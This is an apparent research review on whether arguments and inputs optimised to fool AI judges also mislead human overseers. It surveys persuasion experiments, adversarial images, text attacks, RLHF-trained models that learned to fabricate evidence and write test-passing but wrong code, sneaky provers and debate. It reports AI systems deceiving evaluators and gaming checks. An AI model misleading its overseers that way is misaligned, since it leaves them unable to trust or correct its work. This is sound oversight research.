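A simple warning can help people who trust an AI too readily. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in political attitudes by about 48%. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no clear additional benefit. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in September 2026.

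Warnings had much less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of a catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose an e-book from it. When an AI assistant had instructions to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Adding a warning and visible "Sponsored" labels lowered the rate only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the AI had instructions to hide its intentions, fewer people noticed the steering, but only 40.7% chose a sponsored book, so in this experiment the AI was less persuasive when it was harder to detect.

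*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that warning labels changed how people saw an AI that flattered them, but did not make people less likely to follow its advice.

The results may differ because people in the political experiments already had opinions on the issues. A shopper choosing between unfamiliar books has none, and a sponsored book may be as enjoyable as any other, so ignoring the warning needn't be a mistake. An overseer reading a subanswer on an unfamiliar subject is probably more like the shopper. Orchinik and Rand themselves say that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

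A warning could also make people doubt good arguments as much as bad ones, whereas explanations made Cai and colleagues' model judges more lenient. We can't tell from the political experiments whether people became more discerning, because the topics had reasonable arguments on both sides. A better test for oversight would give correct and incorrect answers to both warned and unwarned people, and compare how many of each kind the two groups reject.

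### Expertise, time and tools

The participants in these experiments were mostly online workers and students, whereas an overseer could be a trained specialist. Some evidence suggests that knowledge helps people resist persuasion. In an exploratory analysis, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that people with more investment expertise moved less towards an AI's financial advice, although they rated the AI higher on moral trust. In the policy experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Jones and colleagues found that true answers had an advantage over false ones only when people were already very confident, and that people who enjoy thinking hard resisted persuasion best.

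These are modest differences within the general public, so extrapolating from them to professional reviewers would be risky. Expertise is also hardest to supply where amplified oversight would matter most, on questions that no single person can judge well. The overseer may know transit planning in general but have no view on the capacity of a particular tunnel. On that point, the overseer is like the students who weren't sure of their answers.

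Professionals also have a role to protect, unlike survey participants. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test, an AI agent pressed an outside software maintainer to accept harmful code, and he refused. However, one refusal is weak evidence of how other reviewers would respond.

The experiments also ruled out many of the checks a careful reviewer would use. Liu and colleagues banned web searches, Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't let people leave the browser window. Hackenburg and colleagues ended a conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes. These rules were reasonable, since participants could otherwise have looked up the answers or asked another AI. But the results describe people who had to rely on what they already knew and what the persuader told them.

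With time and a search engine, an overseer could check the three claims that mattered most and ignore the other 34. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments suggest that access to evidence helps, at least when no one is trying to mislead the raters. But each extra hour H spends checking a subanswer leaves fewer examples for H′ to learn from.

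## Adversarial images and altered sentences shown to people

In the persuasion experiments, an AI wrote arguments for human readers. Some older experiments came closer to testing transfer, because researchers built an input to fool a model and then showed the same input to people. Most of this work used adversarial images, which are ordinary photographs with small pixel changes that make a vision model misclassify them. The model might label a school bus an ostrich, while a person sees a school bus with faint noise. Until 2018, the usual view was that such changes had no effect on human perception.

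### Photographs altered to fool ten networks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested that view with photos of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. Since nobody can compute gradients for a person, the researchers attacked ten vision networks at once. An image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one that the attacker can't inspect. For each photo and wrong class y, they searched for an altered photo X′ that minimised

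−log P(y | X′), with no pixel changing by more than ε,

where P combines the ten networks' probabilities. They set ε to 32 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. People could see a change of this size, but they could generally still tell what the photo showed if they had time to look. The researchers kept only images that fooled all ten networks. Those images also fooled two further networks between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the network and the subject of the photo.

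They also adapted the networks to mimic human eyesight, which is sharp only near the centre of gaze. An added layer blurred the photo more towards the edges before each network processed it, so the attack couldn't rely on fine detail that a person would miss.

The 38 participants saw each photo for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two classes. People make mistakes even on unaltered photos when they see them this briefly, so a small effect is easier to detect. A short exposure also limits feedback from later to earlier stages of visual processing, and the networks had no such feedback.

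A fall in accuracy could mean only that the noise made the photos harder to see, so the researchers ran two controls. In one, they turned the noise pattern upside down before adding it to the photo. The flipped pattern added the same amount of noise but almost never changed the networks' answers. In the other, neither option was correct. For example, people might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the researchers had altered the photo towards "dog". If the noise only made the photo harder to see, people should have chosen each option equally often.

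Participants chose the targeted option more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. When the right answer was available, they did worse with the attack than with the upside-down noise in 61 of 91 cases, counting each participant once for each pair of classes they saw. Chance would give about 45. A later analysis of the same data estimated that the attack increased errors by 4 to 9 percentage points. This is good evidence of transfer, because the comparison images had as much noise but didn't fool the models. However, the effect was far weaker in people than in the ten networks, which the attacked photos fooled every time.

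### Without a time limit

Elsayed and colleagues thought that people with unlimited time were generally not fooled, but they had mostly checked this informally. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested it formally. In an untimed version of the cat and dog task, people misclassified 13.5% of the attacked photos, compared with 8.9% in the control condition. This 4.6-point increase is within the range for the timed experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different participants and the timed one covered more image subjects, but it gives little reason to think the time limit produced most of the effect. The researchers accept that some of the effect may have come from noise covering important parts of the animal.

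They then ran three untimed experiments with much smaller changes, setting ε between 2 and 16. Each had nearly 400 participants, who saw two altered versions of one photo and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. The photo might show an omelette, so participants couldn't choose based on its real subject. They favoured the version that the networks scored as more cat-like, by roughly 3 to 7 points above chance. In one experiment, the researchers asked about two different classes for the same pair of images, and people's choices changed with the question, which a general preference for the sharper image couldn't explain.

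Again, the effect was much weaker in people. With ε at 2, people's choices in that experiment followed the attack 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers hadn't used to build it. People also made few mistakes when classifying the images one at a time, even with ε at 16. The alterations seem to influence people mainly when nothing else distinguishes the two images.

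Ties are common in AI training, where human raters often compare two similar answers. A two-point bias hardly matters for any single comparison, but training could pick it up over many thousands of comparisons if it always pointed the same way. Experiments with pictures can't show whether wording can bias raters this subtly.

The blurring layer was not essential, as the researchers found no reliable evidence that it strengthened the effect. They think people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. If so, learning from similar material may be enough for a model to share some of the brain's weaknesses, even if it isn't built like one.

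### When the picture itself has changed

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which images fooled people more easily if the attacked network had first been trained to resist attacks. People sometimes got these images wrong even with extra time. In the paper's own small study, people gave the original label to only about 90% of the images altered to fool a robust network.

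But they attribute the other 10% to images that no longer fit their original labels. If an attack has to draw something dog-like into a photo of a cat to fool a robust network, a person who answers "dog" may be describing the picture correctly. Elsayed and colleagues could mostly avoid this problem because unhurried viewers still saw the original animal, so hurried viewers' answers could be judged against theirs. When unhurried viewers also change their answers, researchers need another way to decide which answer is right.

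Robust networks still don't classify images the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks gave different answers, and had 60 people classify them without a time limit. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice of other people matched them at least 85% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because the two networks always disagreed and exactly one of them matched each person's choice. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks, which agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

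How often people agree with a machine's label also depends on which images and answer options researchers give them. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could anticipate how machines would label many kinds of adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour, and found that agreement fell to near chance when such factors were controlled for. Veerabadran and colleagues' paired images are less open to this objection because both versions came from the same photo, but the effect they found was small.

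### Sentences altered word by word

The nearest equivalent for text is a word-substitution attack. The attacker starts with a text that a classifier labels correctly and replaces words, often with near-synonyms, until the label changes. In one example from *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), an attack replaced "dullest" with "neatest" in a film review, and the classifier then labelled the review positive. Readers still rated it very negative, presumably because the rest of the review made the writer's opinion clear.

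These attacks are meant to fool the classifier without changing what people understand. Researchers therefore test whether readers notice the changes and whether the meaning stays the same. If a reader gives the altered text a different label from the original, that counts against the attack.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine attacks by showing 378 people film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Participants thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts and 21.4% of the originals. They found about 45% of the changed words in texts they suspected, and 52% when the researchers told them how many words had changed. Participants knew to look for alterations, so someone reading for another purpose might notice fewer.

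The attacks also often damaged the meaning of the texts. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals but 71.9% of the altered texts. When they saw the two versions together, they gave the preservation of meaning an average rating of 2.11 on a scale from 1 (not preserved) to 4 (preserved).

Mozes and colleagues got better results for the same kinds of attack. The table shows how often readers still gave the original label.

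| Attack | Dyrmishi's study | Mozes's study |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55% | 82% |
| Particle swarm (PSO) | 64% | 82% |
| Fast genetic search | 84% | 86% |
| TextFooler | 86% | 93% |

Mozes and colleagues used whole film reviews, where a few changed words may matter less than in a 50-word text. They also averaged the ratings of several readers, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Newer attacks also had small effects in their developers' own tests. For *TF-Attack* (2024), ten crowd-workers correctly judged 93% of the original film reviews and 87% of the altered ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that small checks by an attack's own developers have tended to be too optimistic.

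Mozes and colleagues also asked 43 people to write attacks by replacing words in reviews while preserving the meaning. The participants watched how the classifier responded as they worked, and they fooled it on about half of the reviews. Their successful attacks that preserved the sentiment took 11 queries on average, compared with about 300 to 141,000 for the algorithms. But readers thought that only 58% of the successful human-written attacks kept the original sentiment.

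Their results also allow a rough test of transfer, since some altered reviews fooled the classifier and others didn't. For the human-written attacks, readers' verdicts differed from the original label on 42% of the reviews that fooled the classifier and 10% of those that didn't. The figures were 18% and 3% for BAE, and 14% and 2% for the genetic search. These gaps could arise without transfer. The simplest explanation is that some edits really did turn a negative review into a positive one, and in those cases neither the classifier nor the readers were fooled. Edits may also have swayed both more easily when a review's opinion was mild.

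### From pixels to arguments

This ambiguity gets worse with persuasive text. Adding faint noise to a photo of a cat doesn't change what the photo shows, so a viewer who changes their answer has made a mistake. But many arguments, such as those about policy, concern questions with no agreed right answer. Even on a factual question, an argument can change what it is reasonable to believe, so someone fooled into a false conclusion by convincing but fabricated evidence may have reasoned well from what they were given.

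The noise in an image also has a measurable size. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people noticed over 80% of alterations with ε at 8 but did poorly with very small ones, and Veerabadran and colleagues found that larger changes had larger effects on people's choices. Counting changed words is less useful, since Dyrmishi and colleagues found no relationship between the number of words replaced and whether readers still gave the right label. This isn't surprising, because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A whole argument has no obvious measure of size. It also has no equivalent of turning an image's noise upside down, which gives a control that differs only in its effect on the model.

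Finally, people can safely ignore the noise in a photo, but they are supposed to respond to an argument's meaning, and an overseer who ignored the reasons for a subanswer would have little to judge it by. Pixel noise is in this respect more like a token-level attack than a semantic one. Its small effect on people is a reason not to assume that inputs that look meaningless to us have no influence. However, gibberish doesn't obviously contain a faint version of an argument in the way that noise can contain a faint version of a cat.

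Time pressure is more relevant to overseers. An overseer with many questions to answer may have only a few minutes for each, and might accept a first impression that more thought would correct. The mechanism would be different, since a brief exposure interrupts visual processing within a fraction of a second, while a deadline prevents someone from rereading, looking up a source or working out their own answer. Extra time would therefore help mainly if the overseer could use it to check something, since looking at a made-up statistic for longer won't reveal that it is made up. Neither Dyrmishi and colleagues nor Mozes and colleagues compared hurried readers with unhurried ones, so measuring how a deadline affects readers of misleading text would require a separate experiment.

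## Whether text that fools a model also fools people

Developers already train language models to write answers that score well with an automatic judge, which is a close parallel in ordinary text to the experiments with altered photographs. If this training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people, the judge and the people share a weakness.

### Training for approval

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fit a reward model to predict the ratings and then train the language model to score highly with it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how the automatic reward scores it. Training uses only the automatic reward, so if the reward model has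 learned people's weaknesses along with their standards, the language model could learn to exploit those weaknesses.

They tested this on two tasks. In the first, a small language model, Llama-2-7B, answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it once with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and once with a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

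The second task was writing programs to solve algorithmic problems. There were too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of the problem's tests (34 on average). They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with human verdicts (0.59) nearly as closely as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

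People then judged the models' outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after the training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

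| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were barely more correct, but readers approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward, readers did worse than chance.

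The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument had changed. The comparison is looser for programs, which can be wrong in many ways, so a program might be harder to fault after training because it is closer to being correct. But in one published example, the program written after training passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier one, and still passed every test that the evaluator wrote.

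The evaluators' comments suggest how training improved the model's arguments. The model made up evidence both before and after training, but afterwards the made-up evidence was more relevant and included convincing statistics. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Its programs became harder to read, so people relied more on running tests.

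Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training, so they weren't trying less hard either.

### Why this counts as transfer

The model learned to score well with a reward model, without feedback from the evaluators during training, and what it learned also worked on them. Wen and colleagues compared whole models and didn't sort arguments by whether they had fooled the reward model, so the study doesn't give the two probabilities in the definition of transfer. But they held the question and the wrong answer fixed while varying the argument, which the studies of ordinary errors could not do.

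The researchers repeated the training with a reward for true correctness, to check whether any further training would have made the outputs more polished and so more convincing. They then had people judge the outputs on 160 of the questions. This time the outputs became more correct, and people's acceptance of wrong ones rose much less. In the reading task, the arguments were mostly unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. In programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Rewarding a substitute for human approval therefore seems to have caused most of the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

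The time limit matters a great deal because the readers had only three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, or around 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They could look up a claim in the passage but couldn't read all of it, so an invented quotation or a selective summary was hard to catch. The study can't show how much the effect would shrink if readers had an hour per question. The models were also small ones from 2023. A more capable model might learn to mislead people better, or it might get more answers right.

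No one had asked the model to mislead people. This is close to Christiano's worry about systems that optimise hard for human approval. In the 2018 version of iterated amplification, though, X only learns to predict answers and isn't rewarded for persuading anyone. The finding applies more directly to a variant in which X is rewarded when H′, the model that imitates the human, approves of its answer. H′ would then have the same role as the reward model fitted to people's verdicts.

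### The same hidden mistakes shown to models and people

The automatic judges in that study imitated human approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained their judge, a small model called the verifier, on whether solutions to grade-school maths problems were correct. A much larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

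The researchers repeated this for several rounds, each time training a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds. The verifiers became harder to fool, and the mistakes that still got past them became subtler. An early sneaky solution might contain several obvious errors or wander off the subject, while a later one might look sound except for one step that translated the problem into the wrong equation.

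Ten paid reviewers then judged sneaky solutions from different rounds, with one minute for each. Their accuracy started fairly high but fell from round to round, which suggests that mistakes that could fool a better verifier were also harder for people to spot. However, the reviewers saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or boredom could also have caused the decline. Kirchner and colleagues call this pilot study potentially flawed.

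Their main experiment was better designed, but it covered the helpful solutions. Seventy-five reviewers had 45 seconds to judge each randomly assigned solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the models' training went on. The researchers were surprised that solutions easier for a small model to check were also easier for people, because the verifier was never trained to imitate people.

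Both results could occur because the mistakes are hard to find, even if models and people are not persuaded by the same things. Any hurried reader will struggle to find one wrong step in an otherwise clean solution. The harm is the same whether an overseer accepts a wrong solution because the mistake was hard to find or because the writing was persuasive. But the remedy is different, because someone who redoes the arithmetic will catch a hidden mistake however well the solution is written.

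Rewarding a model for correctness rather than approval may keep it from learning to mislead people, but it doesn't ensure that they can follow what it writes. In the same study, when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for correct answers, it became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Reviewers became slower and less accurate at judging them.

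### One adviser or two debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a less drastic way to optimise arguments, with questions from the same reading test. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the same model picked the one it rated most persuasive. People then judged the results.

In some conversations, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was right half the time. In others, two debaters argued for opposite answers. The judges couldn't see the story the questions were about, but they could see which quotations were genuine because software checked each one against the text. The main test had 21 judges and 47 questions.

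| Help available | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

People did better with an adviser who was wrong half the time than with no adviser at all, even though a model had selected the adviser's arguments for persuasiveness. In contrast, wrong answers often convinced the readers studied by Wen and colleagues, although they had the passage in front of them. The checked quotations probably explain some of the difference, since a made-up quotation helped mislead those readers. The judges in the debate study also had more time. They spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each. They also knew that an adviser might be arguing for the wrong answer.

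An overseer who reads a single subanswer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues looked for the causes of every wrong verdict, and some verdicts had more than one. With a single adviser, the judge couldn't get the adviser to reveal the evidence against its answer in 74% of the errors. The judge trusted the adviser without any plausible evidence in only 14%. The adviser could quote the story accurately and still mislead by leaving something out, and checking the quotations wouldn't reveal the omission. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply what is missing. The most common cause of wrong verdicts in debates (67% of errors) was that the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

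The results for people don't show how much selecting persuasive arguments contributed. In tests with model judges, where the researchers could vary the selection, choosing from more versions of an argument made a single adviser more misleading and lowered the judges' accuracy. In debates, it raised their accuracy because it helped the side with the right answer more than the other side.

The comparison for people is cruder. Model judges had given the debaters Elo ratings, the kind of score used to rank chess players, of 141 for GPT-4 Turbo, 79 for a version of Claude 2.1 and −60 for a version of GPT-3.5. People also found GPT-4 Turbo the most persuasive, but they found the other two about equally persuasive. Model judges would have picked Claude over GPT-3.5 about 69% of the time, given the 139-point gap between them. The model judges' ranking therefore carried over to people only in part.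 The debaters were also different models, so GPT-4 Turbo may have persuaded people better because it was more capable, not because a model had selected its arguments.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which the judges already held beliefs, rather than questions about an obscure science-fiction story. People who followed a debate were 70.1% accurate, while models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate. The higher accuracy favours using models as judges, but it also makes them imperfect stand-ins for people, since they must have avoided some of the mistakes that the people made. An attacker who tested arguments on such a model could discard some that would have worked on the person it imitated.

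People and models differed again in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which also looked at judges with prior beliefs. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but weaker AI models did not correct themselves this way. The researchers think the benefit to people extended to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference was far from statistically significant.

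### Ordinary arguments that changed someone's mind

In all of these experiments, AI wrote the text and, in most, also optimised it. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked whether ordinary human arguments persuade both models and people. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters use a delta symbol to mark replies that change their minds.

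The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The researchers gave eight models the post with one reply at a time and prompted each model to play the poster and report whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

To measure agreement, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

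κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the model and the poster agreed, and p_e is the share expected if their answers were unrelated. Since exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, a model that answered at random would be right half the time, however often it said yes. This makes p_e equal to 0.5, and the formula becomes

κ = 2p_o − 1.

The kappas ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models therefore agreed with the posters on 54% to 59% of the replies, when guessing would have given 50%.

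Kappa can also be turned into the probability that matters for transfer. If a model with a kappa of 0.178 says yes to half of the replies, then

P(human persuaded | model persuaded) ≈ 59%,

compared with 50% for replies in general. So there is some transfer, but not much.

The models accepted replies at very different rates. Based on the published error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about a third. Only 53% of the replies Gemini accepted had persuaded the poster, compared with 59% for GLM. A model that accepts nearly everything can't be a good guide to what persuades people, though a model that accepts fewer replies isn't necessarily a better one.

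Every pair of models agreed more with each other (kappas from 0.190 to 0.548) than any model did with the posters, though the difference was slight for the pair that agreed least. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary errors.

### What persuaded people and what persuaded models

Longer replies and replies with links persuaded both people and models more often. This is consistent with the experiments on AI persuasion, where the number of factual claims predicted success. But people responded better to new material and confident language, while models responded better to replies that stayed close to the wording of the post.

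Chen and colleagues also had a model label each reply as appealing to reason, emotion, credibility or some combination of these. Replies that used emotion alone persuaded people 41.67% of the time and the models 24.34%, but only about 60 replies (1%) were of this kind, so the human figure could easily be off by 12 points. There is firmer evidence that combinations including credibility persuaded the models more often than they persuaded people. The roughly 900 replies that combined all three appeals persuaded the models 66% of the time and people 57%.

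If these differences hold for attacks, a search against a general-purpose model would produce arguments with too many credentials and too little emotion for a human audience. Tests on models might then overstate the danger that an invented expert endorsement poses to a careful reader and understate the danger of an emotional appeal.

The low kappas don't prove that models and people reason differently. Each post's author knew things about their own life and views that the models couldn't. Another person playing that author might have done little better, but the study didn't test this. The labels are also imperfect, because a reply could count as a failure even if it started a discussion that eventually changed the poster's mind.

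The models' answers also depended on the role they were given. All eight were less likely to say the poster would be persuaded when they predicted the reaction as outside observers than when they answered as the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same answer in both roles only 41% of the time. Experiments that ask a model to imagine being persuaded may therefore not predict how the same model behaves as a judge.

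The main limitation is that the replies were not attacks. The writers of the replies were mostly trying to make an honest case, and no model had helped them choose their words. Changing one's mind on a matter of opinion also isn't an error, so the study measures how much persuasion in general overlaps between people and models, but not how much their mistakes overlap.

### Why weak overlap can still be dangerous

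The two most informative results seem to conflict. Arguments that persuaded a model were only slightly more likely than others to have persuaded a person on ChangeMyView. But in the study by Wen and colleagues, training against an automatic judge made wrong answers much more convincing to readers.

The choice of stand-in for human judges probably explains part of this. The reward models had learned from people's verdicts, and the programming rule copied the way people test code, whereas the models on ChangeMyView were general-purpose assistants playing the role of a stranger. A system built to predict people's approval should share more of their weaknesses than one built to be useful. The maths experiment is a partial exception because its verifier learned only from correct and incorrect solutions, but the difficulty of finding a mistake may be all that carried over to people.

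Optimisation also magnifies a small overlap. Suppose that texts vary in how strongly they affect a model and how strongly they affect a particular reader, that both effects follow a bell curve, and that the two have a correlation of r. An attacker writes n texts and keeps the one with the strongest effect on the model. On average, its effect on the reader is then higher than that of a typical text by

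r × M(n)

standard deviations, where M(n) is the average maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For 90 texts, M(n) is about 2.5.

Under these assumptions, a kappa of 0.178 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. If one in ten of the original texts would have convinced the reader, the selected text would have about a 27% chance of doing so. If the correlation were 0.59, as it was between the programming rule and people's verdicts, the chance would be about 58%. The assumptions are crude, but they show that selection can nearly triple an attacker's chance of success even when the model predicts the reader's verdict poorly.

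The calculation would be too pessimistic if the correlation weakened for extreme texts, and there is reason to think it often does. A search that optimizes hard against one judge may find arguments that exploit a quirk only that judge has. Many of PAIR's apparent successes against recent models disappeared when other models checked them. Requiring the text to be readable prevents some of these exploits but not all. However, Wen and colleagues trained their models with reinforcement learning, which optimizes far harder than picking the best of 90. Their models still misled people, so the overlap between what fools a model and what fools people evidently survived in that case.

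Whether an attack on a model also fools people depends on what the attacker optimised it against, how much they optimised it, and how much time and evidence the reader has. An argument optimised over thousands of rounds against an imitation of the overseer is much more worrying than a successful jailbreak of a general-purpose model.

### An experiment that would settle more

None of these studies cleanly separates the effect of fooling a model from everything else that makes a text convincing, though some had almost all the materials needed to do so. For example, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) extends the maths experiment by training a separate model to rewrite solutions, including a sneaky version that tries to get wrong solutions past the verifier. But it did not test how easily people could check the rewritten solutions.

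A more decisive test could work as follows:

1. Choose questions with known answers that readers could check but are unlikely to know already, and fix one wrong answer to each.
2. Have an attacker model write and revise arguments for the wrong answer until a target model accepts one, and keep the failed attempts as well.
3. Show every argument to the target several more times, so that a lucky success doesn't count as an effective attack.
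4. Pair each successful argument with a failed one from the same search that has a similar length, number of factual claims and reading difficulty.
5. Run the same search for right answers, to find out whether readers become worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient.
6. Assign the arguments at random to trained judges, none of whom sees the same question twice.

The main result would be the difference between how often judges accept the successful arguments and how often they accept the matched failures. The failures serve as a control, as the upside-down noise did for images. They come from the same source and support the same conclusion as the successful arguments, but they don't fool the model. If arguments work on both people and models because they contain more claims, matching on the number of claims would hide the effect the experiment is meant to detect. Running the comparison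 with and without matching on the number of claims would show how much of any transfer comes from that number alone.

It would be worth attacking both a general-purpose model and a model trained to predict these judges' own verdicts, as H′ would be. If only attacks on the second model also fooled the judges, the existing research on jailbreaks would be weak evidence about human overseers, and developers would have a strong reason to keep outsiders from querying H′. If neither kind of attack fooled judges who had time and sources, the premise that humans are secure enough to start with would be considerably more plausible. Testing the arguments on a third model would show whether they fool people less easily than they fool another AI.

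This wouldn't be especially expensive. Telling an acceptance rate of 30% from one of 40% takes about 360 readings in each group by the usual statistical standards. At ten minutes per reading, the two groups would take 120 hours, less than the 150 hours of human evaluation that Wen and colleagues used. The real number would be higher, because readings of the same argument, or by the same judge, aren't fully independent. Adding a second target, arguments for right answers, and judges with more time or a search engine would multiply the cost, but a large AI company could still easily afford it.

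Even then, the experiment would measure only failures of judgement. Failures of cooperation are much harder to study, because researchers can't reasonably try to talk real reviewers into sabotaging their employer's work, and volunteers in a simulated company would know that the sabotage did no harm.

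## Whether breaking questions into parts stops a persuasive attack

Christiano's main defence of iterated amplification against attacks is to break questions into small parts. If the tree splits every question finely enough, each person or model in it sees only a piece too small to contain a persuasive attack. People would then only need to be hard to fool on short, simple questions, which is much easier than resisting an AI that argues at length.

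### The complexity argument

Suppose we could measure how complex a question is. Christiano uses k_A for the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. He also supposes that a group can keep splitting questions into simpler ones until it reaches foundational questions, which are too simple to split and have complexity k₀. The argument then runs:

1. If k₀ is less than k_A, every foundational question is safe, because no attack is that simple.
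2. The group splits any question of complexity k_A or more into pieces below k_A, which are also safe.
3. An attack on the group therefore has to be more complex than the simplest attack on one person.
4. Now treat the group as a single agent and build a larger group out of such agents. Each time someone repeats this, the simplest attack becomes more complex, until nobody could find one.

To define complexity, Christiano imagines asking a person to pick a question at random. The person might type random characters, think of something from their own life, or flip coins to choose a subject. Half the time, they think up some other question and pick one of the subquestions that would arise in answering it. If μ(Q) is the probability that they end up with question Q, its complexity is

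k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the chance that a question comes up. A 10-bit question comes up about once in 1,000 draws.

A subquestion Q′ can be simpler than the question it came from because many other questions also lead to it. "What did comparable rail tunnels cost?" could arise in choosing between two transit designs, auditing a budget or writing the history of a railway. Let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that lead to Q′, and suppose that each has N subquestions. Then

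μ(Q′) ≥ [μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …] / 2N,

because the person picks a subquestion half the time and has N to choose from. Q′ is simpler than Q if Q contributes less than 1/(2N) of the total in brackets. With 16 subquestions this is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquestion has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original question. In other words, someone who saw only Q′ should have less than a 1-in-32 chance of guessing Q.

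If 1,000 equally likely questions lead to the subquestion about tunnels, it is at least about 5 bits simpler than any of them. But if a node copies out the attacker's whole argument and asks, "Is this convincing?", perhaps only one question leads to that subquestion, and the formula allows it to be 5 bits more complex than the original question. Splitting protects the nodes only if the subquestions omit most of the original text.

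Christiano also estimates how complex a question can safely be for a careful overseer, such as an AI researcher who knows about these problems. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million a year. He suspects that people trying to write attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random draws would, so the group's year of work could be equivalent to about 100 million random questions. He would be surprised if they found an attack that worked on a careful overseer. He feels safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack and unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he isn't sure where in between attacks would appear.

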